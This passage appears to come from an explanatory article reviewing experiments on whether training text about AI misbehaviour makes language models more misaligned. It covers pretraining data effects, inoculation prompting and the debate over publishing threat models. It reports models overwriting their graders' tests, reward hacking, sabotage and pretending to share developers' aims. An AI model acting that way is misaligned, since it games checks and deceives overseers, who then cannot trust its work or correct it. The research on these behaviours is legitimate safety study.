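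The most serious form of cheating remained rare. The researchers gave the Haiku models simple further training in how to format answers, then gave them programming problems in which a model could overwrite the test that graded it. The model trained on the unfavourable documents tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither collection. More realistic training in how to behave as an assistant reduced these attempts to about zero. Some milder effects remained after that training but were much weaker.

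In a further experiment, after later training had made reward-seeking rare, the researchers put the models in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those trained on the unfavourable documents showed substantially more reward-seeking. The documents may therefore leave a tendency that ordinary tests miss. Hu and colleagues stress that they used a very large amount of text on a single subject, about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) in the unfavourable collection, which is quite different from including an occasional warning among other internet text.

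### Four models trained on different text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, along with unfavourable descriptions of other intelligent machines and creatures. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

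The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as making a successor loyal to the model's own values instead of its developers' aims. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effects extended to new situations.

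| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding favourable documents had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents did not cover. This is good evidence that descriptions of AI can shape how a model answers. The evidence that warnings do harm is weaker. Adding documents about bad behaviour raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51% in situations the documents covered and had no effect elsewhere. With only two options, a model that ignored the question would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the increase may mean that the model lost a slight preference for good behaviour, not that it came to prefer bad behaviour.

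The comparison between the first two rows supports the hypothesis better, because it involves text that people wrote. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as warnings. Tice and colleagues add that the filtered model had probably learned little about why an AI system might deceive anyone. It may have chosen the misaligned action less often because it did not identify that action's advantage.

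All four models then received the same further training in following instructions and answering safely. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the covered situations, compared with 9% for the model with added favourable documents. The model that had read about AI behaving badly now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. However, adding the unfavourable documents only near the end of pretraining produced a lasting increase in misaligned choices, so the timing seems to matter, though nobody yet understands why.

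### Permission and prohibition during training

A model can also learn bad behaviour from the reward itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned rewards. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims.

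When the model learned to cheat despite instructions not to, its misbehaviour spread beyond cheating. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

The proposed explanation is that human-written text connects cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that earns rewards by breaking a rule becomes more like a character who breaks rules, and such characters also lie and sabotage. If the instructions allow the cheating, an obedient assistant could do the same thing. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), gives a somewhat different explanation, in which a model that learns shortcuts picks up a general strategy of gaming the evaluator instead of doing the task. Either or both could be true.

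*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested permission in a simpler form of training, where models imitate written examples. The researchers took programming solutions that passed one visible test but would fail on other inputs, and added an instruction asking for that kind of solution. Models trained with the instruction cheated less when tested without it than models trained on the same solutions alone. Instructions on unrelated subjects worked much less well, so the benefit did not come just from changing the wording between training and testing.

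Training makes the given response more likely after the given prompt. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time when nobody asks it to and 80% of the time when somebody does. Teaching it to cheat every time requires a large change if the prompt doesn't ask for cheating but only a small one if it does, so including the request leaves less for the model to learn about cheating in general. Consistent with this, instructions that more strongly produced the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where Wichers and colleagues could calculate one. But the method can be fragile. In a test of whether models would stop agreeing with users' wrong answers, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in the instruction made the method much less effective.

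In these experiments, prohibiting a behaviour is dangerous only because training still rewards that behaviour. If developers could reliably detect cheating and stop rewarding it, the model would not learn that disobedience succeeds. Human thought suppression is different because checking for a forbidden thought may itself bring the thought to mind.

Permission may also move the bad behaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under the instruction to be a "malicious, evil assistant" later misbehaved under some other prompts, including a harmless one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied the idea earlier in training, using an invented word to mark the bad behaviour as belonging to a kind of quarantine. On questions similar to the training material, the model gave misaligned answers 21% of the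 time with an ordinary prompt, 51% when the prompt mentioned a quarantine and 43% when it mentioned a simulation. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could miss misbehaviour that appears under other prompts.

### Silence, filtering or favourable examples

Some people have concluded that researchers should say less about how AI might go wrong. A forum post titled *consider keeping your threat models private* cites Hu and colleagues' results to argue that publishing descriptions of dangerous behaviour may make AI systems more likely to carry it out. Turner proposed that developers test for the effect and change the training data, not that people stop writing.

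The existing evidence gives little support for staying silent about feared behaviour. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of unfavourable documents, equivalent to roughly 800,000 essays of 5,000 words, and found a small increase in the behaviour, which later training reversed. One author's silence would make a negligible difference by comparison. Even if most authors stayed silent, decades of science fiction would remain in the training data.

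Not writing about feared behaviour would also have drawbacks. People who build or regulate AI systems need to know how these systems can fail, and researchers could hardly have designed the experiments described here without published accounts of reward hacking and deception. The favourable documents also relied on such accounts, since many of them described an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it.

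Developers can filter their training data without asking anyone to stop writing. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering reduced misaligned choices, but much less than adding favourable documents did, and doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone. Filtering may still be useful for particular subjects, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor their models, which could help a model avoid detection. Adding favourable documents reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well, so a developer could try this without training a new model from the beginning.

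It is uncertain whether these results apply to the most advanced models. The 6.9-billion-parameter model is far smaller, and the researchers trained each version only once. Larger models may be more susceptible, since in Hu and colleagues' study the unfavourable documents increased explicit reasoning about rewards most in the larger models. But leading developers do much more training after pretraining, which could weaken the effect.

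Tice and colleagues also measured models' answers to a questionnaire, not their behaviour over a long task. Even the questions without matching documents had the same two-option format and general subject. The favourable documents may therefore have improved the answers more than they would improve behaviour. In a test that used more than the questionnaire, the documents failed to stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful examples.
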